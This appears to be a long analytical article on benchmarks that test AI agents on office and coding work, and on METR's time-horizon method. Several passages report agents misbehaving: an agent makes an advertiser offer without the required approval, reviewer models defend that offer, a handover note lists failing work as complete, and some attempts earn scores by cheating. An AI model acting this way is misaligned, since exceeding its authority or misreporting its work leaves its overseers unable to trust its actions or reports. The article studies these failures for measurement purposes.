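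With that much variation, the score from a single run of 91 such tasks would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, even if the tasks never changed. Some of the variation comes from the judge, since Koc and colleagues point out that repeatability depends on the scoring as well as the agent. AA-Briefcase's rating may be steadier because it uses more than a single pass or fail for each task. Repeating even one scenario for a few models would show how much steadier it is.

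### How much the harness changes

AA-Briefcase runs every model in the same harness, Stirrup, so intervals calculated from those runs cannot include the effect of using a different harness. Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that this effect can be larger than the score gaps between the top models on the leaderboard.

In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in the benchmark's own harness and in toolkits from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used 10 scenarios in which agents did work such as writing software and researching companies. Each score is the average percentage of the rubric that the model satisfied.

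| Model | AgencyBench's own harness | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |

GPT-5.2 scored 6.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 in the neutral harness and 17.8 points lower in Anthropic's. Li and colleagues conclude that models do best with their own developer's tools, perhaps because the developers trained them on those tools. The evidence for this rule is weak. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in its own developer's harness, but GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 in its own, and with 10 scenarios a gain that small could easily be chance. The models also date from late 2025.

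*ShellBench* is newer and much larger, with 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five harnesses. For the 18 models that ran in all five, the scores of the best and worst models in the same harness typically differed by 47.9 percentage points, while the same model's scores in its best and worst harnesses typically differed by 8.3. So the harness can't turn a weak model into a strong one. But among the five best models, the spread was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses.

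Koc and colleagues warn that picking the five best models by score almost guarantees a small spread between them. The spread between harnesses also includes some noise, though with 900 attempts for each pairing, chance alone would probably account for only two or three points. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 63.0% to 55.4%. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-6 Astra won by 64.7% to 60.0%. These results again look like a home advantage, but Claude Fable 5.2 got its highest score in Hermes and GPT-6 Astra got its highest in Pi, harnesses that neither company makes.

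The harness also affects scores on longer work. In the everyday projects that Chua tested, a fuller harness raised the score from 31.5% to 38.5% of subtasks, a relative improvement of more than a fifth.

A model's rating also depends on its effort setting. On the December leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of 1796 at maximum effort, 1758 one setting lower and 1681 at "high". That 115-point range is almost four times the gap between the three leading models. An office that runs the leading model at a lower effort setting, or in its developer's own product, is using a different system from the one rated at the top of the leaderboard.

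Using the same harness for every model is still a sensible way to compare them, because otherwise a good score might reflect a good harness. But the scores only measure how well each model works in Stirrup. Another reasonable harness could quite possibly reverse the order of two models that are 15 or 30 points apart.

### Private tasks

The 91 scored tasks are secret, which affects how far anyone can trust the rating. To make the results harder for developers to game, Artificial Analysis doubled the share of its index that comes from private test material to 40% in September.

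However, the source files leave Artificial Analysis whenever a commercial model works on a task, because these models run on servers belonging to their developers or to cloud companies. The rubric checks also pass through outside servers when the judge models apply them. The material could leak this way, though no leak is known, so its secrecy depends partly on those companies not using or sharing the data.

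If AA-Briefcase has faults like those in WorkBench and Harvey's legal tasks, only Artificial Analysis and its experts can find them, because of the secrecy.

Some designers publish part of a benchmark and hide the rest. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a test in which agents build 17 web products through a series of requests. Eight of the products, the harness and the grader are public, and the other nine products are hidden. Outsiders can inspect the method, and a model that did unusually well on the public products compared with the hidden ones would arouse suspicion. AA-Briefcase's public scenario is less useful for such a comparison, because it doesn't count towards the score and Artificial Analysis publishes only sample results for it.

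*OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers and phones, deals with leaks by replacing its tasks in waves of 300, each meant to be harder than the last. Old answers then stop being useful, but scores from different waves aren't comparable.

Checking results takes more than the published tasks. Koc and colleagues have marked 20 of their 100 tasks for release, but they note that repeating one of their December attempts would also require the exact workspace, the route to the model and the record of the run. They could match their archived records to the published scores for 79 of 94 combinations of model and harness.

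For AA-Briefcase, the most useful data to publish might be the match records, with each task identified only by a number and its scenario. Outsiders could then recalculate the ratings, give presentation a different weight, and calculate intervals that account for the grouping of tasks into four scenarios, without seeing the source files.

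## What agents get wrong, and how much is due to scattered information

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Briefcase in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first, followed by Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 (an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI) and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was about 90 rating points behind Opus 4.8. Even Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the rubric checks. Most of those 31 tasks are probably just hard. Some may contain faulty checks, but a task would need many of these to keep every model at or below half.

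By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, followed closely by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1729, 82 points behind the leader. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 1697 and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max had 1685. Claude Fable has improved quickly. Version 5.2, released in November, is 112 points above version 5.1, released in September, and should win about 66% of comparisons between the two.

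The leaderboard ranks models by rating and doesn't give their current rubric or all-criteria pass rates, so the 3% figure is from June. The current leaders probably complete more tasks than that, but their ratings don't show how many.

### How failures change as models improve

Artificial Analysis sorted the models it tested at launch into three tiers by rubric pass rate: below 15%, 15% to 30%, and 30% or more. Weaker models most often missed relevant source files, submitted unusable deliverables, or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often submitted a usable file that left out some of what the task required. Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common in every tier.

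Artificial Analysis scaled the failures in each tier to add up to 100%, so these results show each kind of failure's share of the total, not how often it happens. Suppose a weak model fails 80 of 100 checks and a strong model fails 45, and each fails 20 of them because it missed a requirement. Missed requirements then make up 25% of the weak model's failures and 44% of the strong model's. This share may be higher for stronger models only because they make fewer of the cruder mistakes.

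Agents missed some requirements that were hidden across the source files and others that were in the task instructions. The messy folder isn't an obvious cause when an agent leaves out a chart that its instructions explicitly required.

### Looking at the finished pages

An agent can write a slide deck with code and submit it without seeing the slides. It can also convert the slides to images and check them for problems such as text running off the page. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which tied for the lead in presentation at launch, inspected images about 21 and 12 times per task, respectively. GPT-5.4 Mini did so about twice per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about once every ten tasks.

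Artificial Analysis suggests that repeated inspection is important for producing strong deliverables. This is plausible, but the only evidence is a correlation across models. A model that is better at design may also check its work more because its developer trained it to do both. Claude Fable 5 inspected its files almost twice as often as Claude Opus 4.8 but did not beat it on presentation. MiniMax's models also inspected their work often, yet MiniMax-M3's combined rating was 240 points below Claude Opus 4.8's.

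In the GDPval experiment, experts preferred GPT-5's deliverables more often after researchers told it to inspect the layout. This is some evidence that inspecting the layout improves the deliverables, but the same prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work and cut excess words, which could explain the improvement. A cleaner test would run one model on the same tasks with and without the image tool.

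### What the file counts show

Artificial Analysis compared pass rates with the number of files each rubric check requires. Top-tier models passed about 55% of checks that required only the prompt and about 40% of those that required five or more source files. Pass rates fell in every tier, and more steeply for weaker models.

The models failed about 45% of the checks that needed no source file and about 60% of those that needed five or more. This difference of 15 percentage points is consistent with scattered information causing failures. But even if the extra files caused the whole difference, they would explain only a quarter of the failures on the checks that needed five or more.

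That estimate of a quarter could be too high, because checks that need more files may also need harder reasoning, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. A check that a memo fits on one page needs no source files and little thought. A check that the memo recommends the right factory site might need a budget, a contract, two forecasts and an email, and an agent could read all five correctly and still weigh them badly.

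The estimate of a quarter could also be too low, because an agent works in the same crowded folders whether or not a particular check depends on them. If it spends most of its effort searching, it may forget an instruction from the prompt, and that failure would be counted under checks that needed no files.

The drop wouldn't require agents to be especially bad at finding files. Suppose that each needed file reduces the chance of passing by the same proportion, q, and that a check needs exactly five files. Then

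0.55 × q⁵ = 0.40,

so q is about 0.94. An agent that missed or misread about 6% of the files it needed would produce the whole drop, with no harder reasoning involved.

The company could run a better test with what it already has, by repeating each task with only the necessary files in the folder and applying the same rubric. If the pass rate on the five-file checks rose from 40% to about 55%, searching would be the main cause of the drop, but if it stayed near 40%, reasoning would be.

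Comparisons between benchmarks also suggest that the number of files isn't decisive. GPT-6 Astra took three sets of office tasks in which an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion:

| Tasks | Median input files | Completed in full by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB healthcare | 16.5 | 11.6% |
| DAYJOB finance | 20.5 | 21.5% |
| OfficeTown | 37 | 74.4% |

The set with the most files has by far the highest completion rate. The sets' rubrics differ in length and strictness, so this doesn't show extra files are harmless. ORGWorld also spreads information widely, but Wong found that the best model still solved more than two-thirds of the workdays.

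### Whether the context window is the limit

Agents might fail on large projects simply because the material doesn't fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can attend to at once. Several recent models have windows of about a million tokens. AA-Briefcase has 25,000 Slack messages, or roughly 6,000 per project. If a message averages 40 tokens, which is a guess, a project's Slack history would take up about a quarter of such a window. Emails, reports and data exports could fill the rest.

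Agents don't have to load everything, though. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do worse with short contexts. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks that require many actions, mostly in programming, information search and tool use. In the ordinary setup, the agent's whole history stayed in the context. With compaction, the model summarised its progress whenever the history reached a set length, and the harness then started a new conversation containing only the task and the summary. The total context limits ranged from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens.

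Accuracy hardly changed. Across all the benchmarks and limits, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 3.7 points lower and 5.6 points higher than with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 3.3 points lower and 4.4 points higher. Each model lost more than two points in at most five of its 22 settings.

The researchers also tried an extreme version in which the agent wrote a new summary after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. The largest context in a typical run was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

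Seven other benchmarks tested long inputs, including questions about sets of company reports, legal documents and government consultations. The researchers stored the documents as files, and the agent read parts of them with ordinary commands, much as AA-Briefcase agents do. Compared with models that received the full text in their prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40.0 points higher, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1.0 and 30.9 points higher. Some of the largest gains probably came from documents that didn't fit in the prompt, since Claude Opus 4.5's context window holds 200,000 tokens and some inputs were several times that size.

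Window size is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on AA-Briefcase, where agents can already read selectively. But Belcak and colleagues didn't test office projects, and they don't rule out that a long context helps with some tasks. Summaries lose information. In their example, an agent that has seen a long series of coin tosses can't later report a particular result if the summary left it out. They propose keeping the full record in a file that the agent can search.

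The harder problem in an office project is knowing what to search for. In most of the long-input tests, the question specifies what the agent has to find. An AA-Briefcase agent may have no reason to check whether someone changed a budget rule in a chat message, and a tool for reading selectively doesn't help if the agent never looks there. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of runs. A larger context window would help only if the agent filled it with material it hadn't known it needed.

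### When agents get every requirement at the start

SWE-CoWork provides the controlled comparison that AA-Briefcase lacks, although its tasks are in programming. Each of its 101 assignments uses a different real software project and places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a note averaging just over 200 words, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for IT professionals. The important requirements are spread over a project board, documents, chat histories and, on average, six colleagues. The agent has eight hours to find them, settle contradictions, write the software and hand it over. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average.

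Private tests then check the software. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only seven of the 101 assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% and completed eight. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. According to Xuan, this raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points for both. The number of assignments completed didn't change.

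The comparison separates finding out what to build from building it. Because the assignments and tests stay the same, harder reasoning can't explain the 16-point difference, though it might explain the drop in AA-Briefcase. GPT-6 Astra failed about 37% of the tests when the requirements were scattered and about 21% when everything was supplied. Scattered requirements therefore account for a little over two-fifths of the tests it failed when it had to find them.

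Missing facts don't account for all of those 16 points. An agent with a full specification doesn't have to question colleagues or decide which of two documents is right, so it has more time to write and test code. The simulated colleagues, all played by GPT-5.6 Terra, may also have been more or less helpful than real ones.

Supplying the requirements wasn't enough to make these agents reliable, but the unchanged completion count doesn't show that scattered requirements never prevent an agent from finishing. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, and each assignment has many tests, so a model that passes 79% of them will still complete very few assignments. With a count of eight out of 101, a real improvement of several percentage points could also go undetected.

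In an analysis of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, so it usually knew whom to ask. But it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it never asked again in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

Agents often failed even when they knew the requirement. Cornelißen reports that, of the failed tests the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed because the agent knew the requirement but implemented it incorrectly. That is close to the 57% of GPT-6 Astra's failures that remained after it received the full specification. The match may be partly luck, since the figures come from different models and methods, but in both cases the agent had the information in more than half of the failures.

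Claude Opus 5.5 also lost track of what it had finished. In 49 runs, it stopped with part of the assignment unfinished. Its handover notes listed 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests.

*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* separately scores how well agents discover a customer's requirements and how well they then meet them. A forward-deployed engineer works with a customer to turn a vague request into a working system. In this 2026 study, the agent had to question a simulated customer about a tool that turns ordinary questions into database queries, then train a model to do the conversion. The best of 15 models discovered more than 80% of the requirements the customer had withheld, while open models discovered 40% to 50%. In the second phase, only 25% of runs met all the acceptance criteria. Like SWE-CoWork, the study found that agents often fall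 short after discovery, but it covers only one customer project, so the percentages could be very different on others.

Office benchmarks could measure this split more often if they recorded what the agent had read. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work with simulated users, separately records whether a requirement was in the specification, whether it reached the agent unchanged, and whether the agent fulfilled it. For AA-Briefcase, each run's command log should show whether the agent opened the necessary file. Evaluators could then separate failed checks where the agent never opened the file from those where it opened the file and still got the answer wrong.

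### Facts that agents find but don't use

DAYJOB is useful for studying failures that come after searching, because its folders are small enough to read in full. Professionals wrote its 130 tasks, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance. The requests are short, with medians of about 43 words in healthcare and 63 in finance. One asks only for "a brief document" about a case for "the upcoming M&M", a hospital meeting that reviews deaths and complications, so the agent has to work out the rest from the files.

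Finley and colleagues estimate that the healthcare tasks would take a professional 13.6 hours on average, and the finance tasks 16.6. For healthcare, the person who wrote each task chose one of eight time ranges, from one to two hours up to more than 40, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. The median healthcare task falls in the five-to-ten-hour range, but a few very long tasks raise the average.

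The researchers tested 30 model configurations, with five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in both fields, meeting every criterion in 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. The median configuration did so in 0.6% of healthcare attempts and 2.5% of finance attempts. Long rubrics partly explain these low rates, but the published failures include mistakes that would matter under any scoring rule.

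In one healthcare task, an urgent-care clinician asks the agent to interpret a patient's laboratory results before discharge. The clinician describes a "textbook" case of Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of the face, for which the patient is taking a steroid. The folder contains nine PDFs, seven of which are administrative forms. According to the chart, the patient has slightly slurred speech and has had neck pain since moving heavy furniture. The chart doesn't record whether the patient can move their forehead or close their eyelids. Together these facts suggest a torn artery in the neck, which can cause a stroke. The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis, withhold the steroid and recommend an urgent transfer to a hospital that can treat strokes.

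GPT-5.6 Sol judged it reasonable to start the steroid and discharge the patient. In its reasoning, it noted the important clue that facial weakness with neck pain could come from a blood vessel, but then concluded, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary." In an attempt on the same records, a Grok model connected the neck pain with the incomplete examination and recommended holding the discharge. The records therefore contained enough information, and GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong by deferring to the requester.

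In a finance task, a furniture retailer wants to know whether to open new stores in 2026 and how to pay for them. Grok 4.6 built forecasts for three possible sites and recommended opening one with borrowed money. By its calculation, the company's debt would be about 2.66 times its earnings, below the 3.00 limit in its loan agreement. But the forecasts for five existing stores added returned goods to sales instead of subtracting them, which made earnings look too high. With that error corrected, the new loan would push the ratio above the limit.

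The later steps in Grok's analysis were consistent with each other, so finding the error required questioning the input, not rechecking those steps.

Scattered evidence does matter in some DAYJOB tasks. The $25.7 million pricing error in the fund reports came from a share price in South African cents that somebody had entered as rand. The screenshot of the price gives the unit as "ZAr" (cents), while the table in the email gives it as "ZAR" (rand). To catch the error, an agent has to open an image attached to the email, compare it with the table and notice that one letter differs in case. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing problems in the same pack but missed this one.

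These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. Finley and colleagues chose them to illustrate particular mistakes, and they don't publish a count of all failures by type.

In October, Surge AI, the company where Finley and colleagues built the benchmark, added 50 tax tasks with 1,789 files. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, at 10.8%, even though an attempt needed to meet only 95% of the criteria. In one task, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. On either date, she could exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. But the owner must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, so she would lose this tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027.

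OpenAI's Astra answered the question about the two dates correctly but didn't mention the deadline in any of its five attempts. Claude Opus mentioned it in all five. If Astra had a 50% chance of mentioning the deadline in each attempt, it would miss it all five times only about 3% of the time. This suggests that Astra tends to answer only the question asked, although Surge AI probably chose the example because the contrast was so clear. More searching wouldn't have helped, because Astra already had the date she moved out.

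### Decisions that belong to someone else

*CoworkerBench* comes closest to measuring how common such failures of judgement are. Its 100 tasks place an agent in a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations. The designers kept the technical work easy so that the difficulty would come from dealing with colleagues. They classified each of the 566 checks as technical or organisational. The agent can pass a technical check, such as updating a schedule correctly, alone with what it has been given. An organisational check depends on somebody else's authority, interests or confidences.

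On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. The best-performing agents failed mostly on organisational checks. On tasks with both kinds of check, 79.0% of these agents' failed runs had passed every technical check. The gap partly reflects the benchmark's design, because harder technical work would have lowered the technical pass rate. But all 20 model configurations did worse on the organisational checks, so the gap isn't specific to one developer's models.

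In one task, the agent is a programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show that an advertiser had paid for. The agent has to rearrange the schedule and tell everyone affected, but it must not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the benchmark, did everything correctly in one of its three runs. In the other two, it offered a slot without approval, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it.

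The rule was in the advertiser's contract, which was among the agent's files, so a failure like this can still begin with a document the agent didn't read or didn't take into account. *CoworkerBench* gives two reasons to think that missing information isn't the whole explanation. One is the effect of raising the models' reasoning effort, which gives them more opportunity to work through the information they have. This cut failures to take a required action by 30%, but cut failures to avoid a prohibited one by only 10%.

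The other comes from asking five models, without showing them the checks, to read 446 runs and decide whether the agent had handled the workday well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed. In the advertiser task, the models approved the two failed runs every time, and 19 of their 30 explanations described the unauthorised offer and defended it. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote that "the slot is hers to schedule".

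A company that has one model review another's messages before they go out would therefore miss most failures of this kind. Giving the reviewer written rules makes a large difference. When the benchmark's judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was given the specific checks, it agreed with human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 runs.

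## How they compare with short coding tests and time horizons

Judge models grade much better when they have written checks to apply. Programming had such checks long before office benchmarks existed, because software developers write automatic tests for their own use.

Code also suits benchmarks because the program, the problem description and the tests all fit in one sandbox, so the designer doesn't have to invent a company around the task. The agent gets quick feedback too, because it can run the program, read the error message and try again.

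Automatic checking also helps developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, but says it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Such training probably helps explain why early coding tests no longer separate the best models.

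### Length is only part of the difference

Length alone doesn't make office benchmarks hard. The coding tests SWE-Marathon and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench are also long, and SWE-CoWork gives agents eight hours for each assignment. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of long tasks in its suite, those that should take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31.

Benchmarks differ in important ways besides length: whether a program can check the result, whether the agent has to discover the requirements, and how soon the agent can notice a mistake.

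| Benchmark | Length | What checks the result | Where the requirements are | Feedback during the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One reported problem | Tests | The report and the code | The agent can run the code |
| METR's software tasks | Up to about 30 hours of human time | Automatic scoring | The instructions | Often code the agent can run |
| SWE-CoWork | Eight-hour limit | Private tests | Documents, chats and colleagues | The agent's own code, and colleagues' answers |
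| HANDBOOK.md | About 17 steps | Programs | A handbook and messages | Responses from the office software |
| AA-Briefcase | Up to 500 turns | Judge models | Instructions and hundreds of files | The agent's own calculations and page images |

HANDBOOK.md is neither long nor hard to check, but agents still fail most attempts because the request leaves out the rules.

A benchmark can grade work reliably without giving the agent good feedback. In SWE-CoWork, a program checks whether the software meets the requirements, but the agent can't see the tests. An agent that misunderstood a colleague can write code that runs perfectly but does the wrong thing.

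Office work has more of these silent mistakes. A program usually stops with an error if an agent misspells a function name, but a forecast built on last month's budget still adds up. An AA-Briefcase agent can recalculate its spreadsheet and look at its slides, but neither check will show that somebody posted a new budget on Slack.

AA-Briefcase differs from SWE-bench Verified in all of these properties, so a gap between a model's scores on the two is weak evidence of how task length affects performance. METR's time horizon addresses length more directly by measuring how success changes as tasks get longer but remain self-contained and automatically scored.

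### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon converts an agent's results on many tasks into an amount of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed it because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark.

METR starts by paying skilled people, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data, reports that the typical task has about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the 228 tasks, usable times were missing or too few people succeeded, so METR used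 an expert's estimate instead.

The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and a program scores them. METR also looks for attempts that got a good score by cheating, and rescores them where necessary. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human completion time, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The curve assumes that each doubling of human time divides the agent's odds of success by the same factor.

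To find the horizon at another success rate, METR (2026) solves the equation for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, and β is 0.8. Its 80% horizon is then

40 × (1/4)^(1/0.8) ≈ 7.1 hours.

This agent would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a week, but it would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person less than a day.

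These hours are how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's page, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. An agent with a 40-hour horizon may therefore finish or fail a 40-hour task in an afternoon.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

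### The constant-failure-rate model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes it as a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and its chance of completing a task is

p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 40-hour horizon gets through any one hour of work with a probability of about 98.3%. Its 80% horizon is

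40 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 12.9 hours.

So a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 13 hours, compared with seven on the logistic curve above. Both curves give 50% at 40 hours, but they differ a good deal at other task lengths.

| Human completion time | Success on the logistic curve (β = 0.8) | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 78% | 87% |
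| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 25% | 6% |

The difference grows when the work has to be very reliable. For a 99% chance of success, the constant-rate model predicts a task length of about 35 minutes, and the logistic curve predicts less than eight minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

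Ord's model fitted METR's original data well. Later analyses used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, whose shape parameter determines whether the failure rate stays constant (a shape of 1), rises or falls. According to Zhao, one of these analyses found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. At the shapes found for models, a 40-hour horizon implies an 80% horizon of 6 to 11 hours, so Ord's 13 hours is probably too optimistic.

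Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". This could happen if an agent makes most of its mistakes early, while it is still finding out what the task involves.

### Why the curve can't show what happens within a task

Zhao argues that horizon data can't support this conclusion, because mixing easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling failure rate. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 160 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 10 hours. Average success is about 73% on 10-hour tasks, so it drops by 27% over the first ten hours of task length. Between 80-hour and 90-hour tasks, it drops only from 35.6% to 34.0%, a relative drop of less than 5%. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall steeply across the mix because the agent already fails almost all hard tasks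 at 80 hours.

Repeated attempts give more information about how the failure rate changes during a task. If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, four independent attempts carry the same total risk of failure as one attempt at a task four times as long. The horizon for succeeding four times in a row should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, or 10 hours instead of 40. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, or about 17 hours. Taken at face value, this means that the failure rate rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's later conclusion.

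That interpretation assumes, among other things, that the opening hour of a long task is as hard as a whole one-hour task. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked for a series of steps and then for a series twice as long with the same beginning. In all four, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps when more steps followed. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of this drop, although they added only 144 tokens for one of the models.

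The experiments used an artificial task, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in office work. But their results are consistent with Chua's finding that agents do worse on a subtask inside a project than on the same subtask alone. Long tasks evidently differ from short ones in more than length. Both results support the idea that AA-Briefcase's crowded folders also cause failures on checks that need no source file.

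### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best agents. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate, so the new model's horizon could be anywhere from slightly longer than the old one's to nearly 14 times as long.

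The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks. When an agent succeeds on most tasks in a suite, its success rate falls to 50% near or beyond the length of the longest tasks, where there is little data to fit the curve. In May, METR added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's researchers therefore added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every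 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year. By Cotra's account, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, or somewhat less than fourfold growth a year. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March already thought this was much too low.

The human times behind the new figures are less reliable than those behind the older ones. Faisal reports that most of them are estimates rather than measured times. Estimates are hard to avoid for tasks this long, since four timed attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work. But the experts who estimated times for APEX-Agents overestimated by about a quarter on tasks under two hours, and they may be further off on tasks that take weeks.

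The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful.

Faisal agrees that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, but also quotes METR as rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". The article's summary, however, says that no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work. METR's two judgements can both be right if a design can be acceptable without being one METR would adopt, but neither article explains what the bar is. Either way, models have improved at designing evaluations over the past year, though not enough for METR to use their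 designs.

The update has too few judgement tasks to show how fast models are improving at this kind of work. METR had already seen the same contrast in June. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise (METR, 2026).

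### Which parts of the horizon hold up

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has called the horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this as an example of how heavily people rely on the chart. The statistical criticisms affect some uses of the chart much more than others.

METR treats the human times as exact, which is a weakness. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler, allows them to vary. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded, and those who failed would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for failed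 human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. There is a simple reason for this. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, then

log₂(c × h) = log₂(c) + log₂(h),

so every point on the logarithmic chart moves up or down by the same distance, and the slope doesn't change. Applied to the new doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of 10% would mean growth of between eightfold and thirteenfold a year, which is rapid in either case.

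An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have found stronger people for the harder tasks. Their measured times would then be too short mainly for long tasks. That would make the newest models' horizons too low, and the true growth would be even faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian examined whether tasks that take people longer are always harder for AI. They refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

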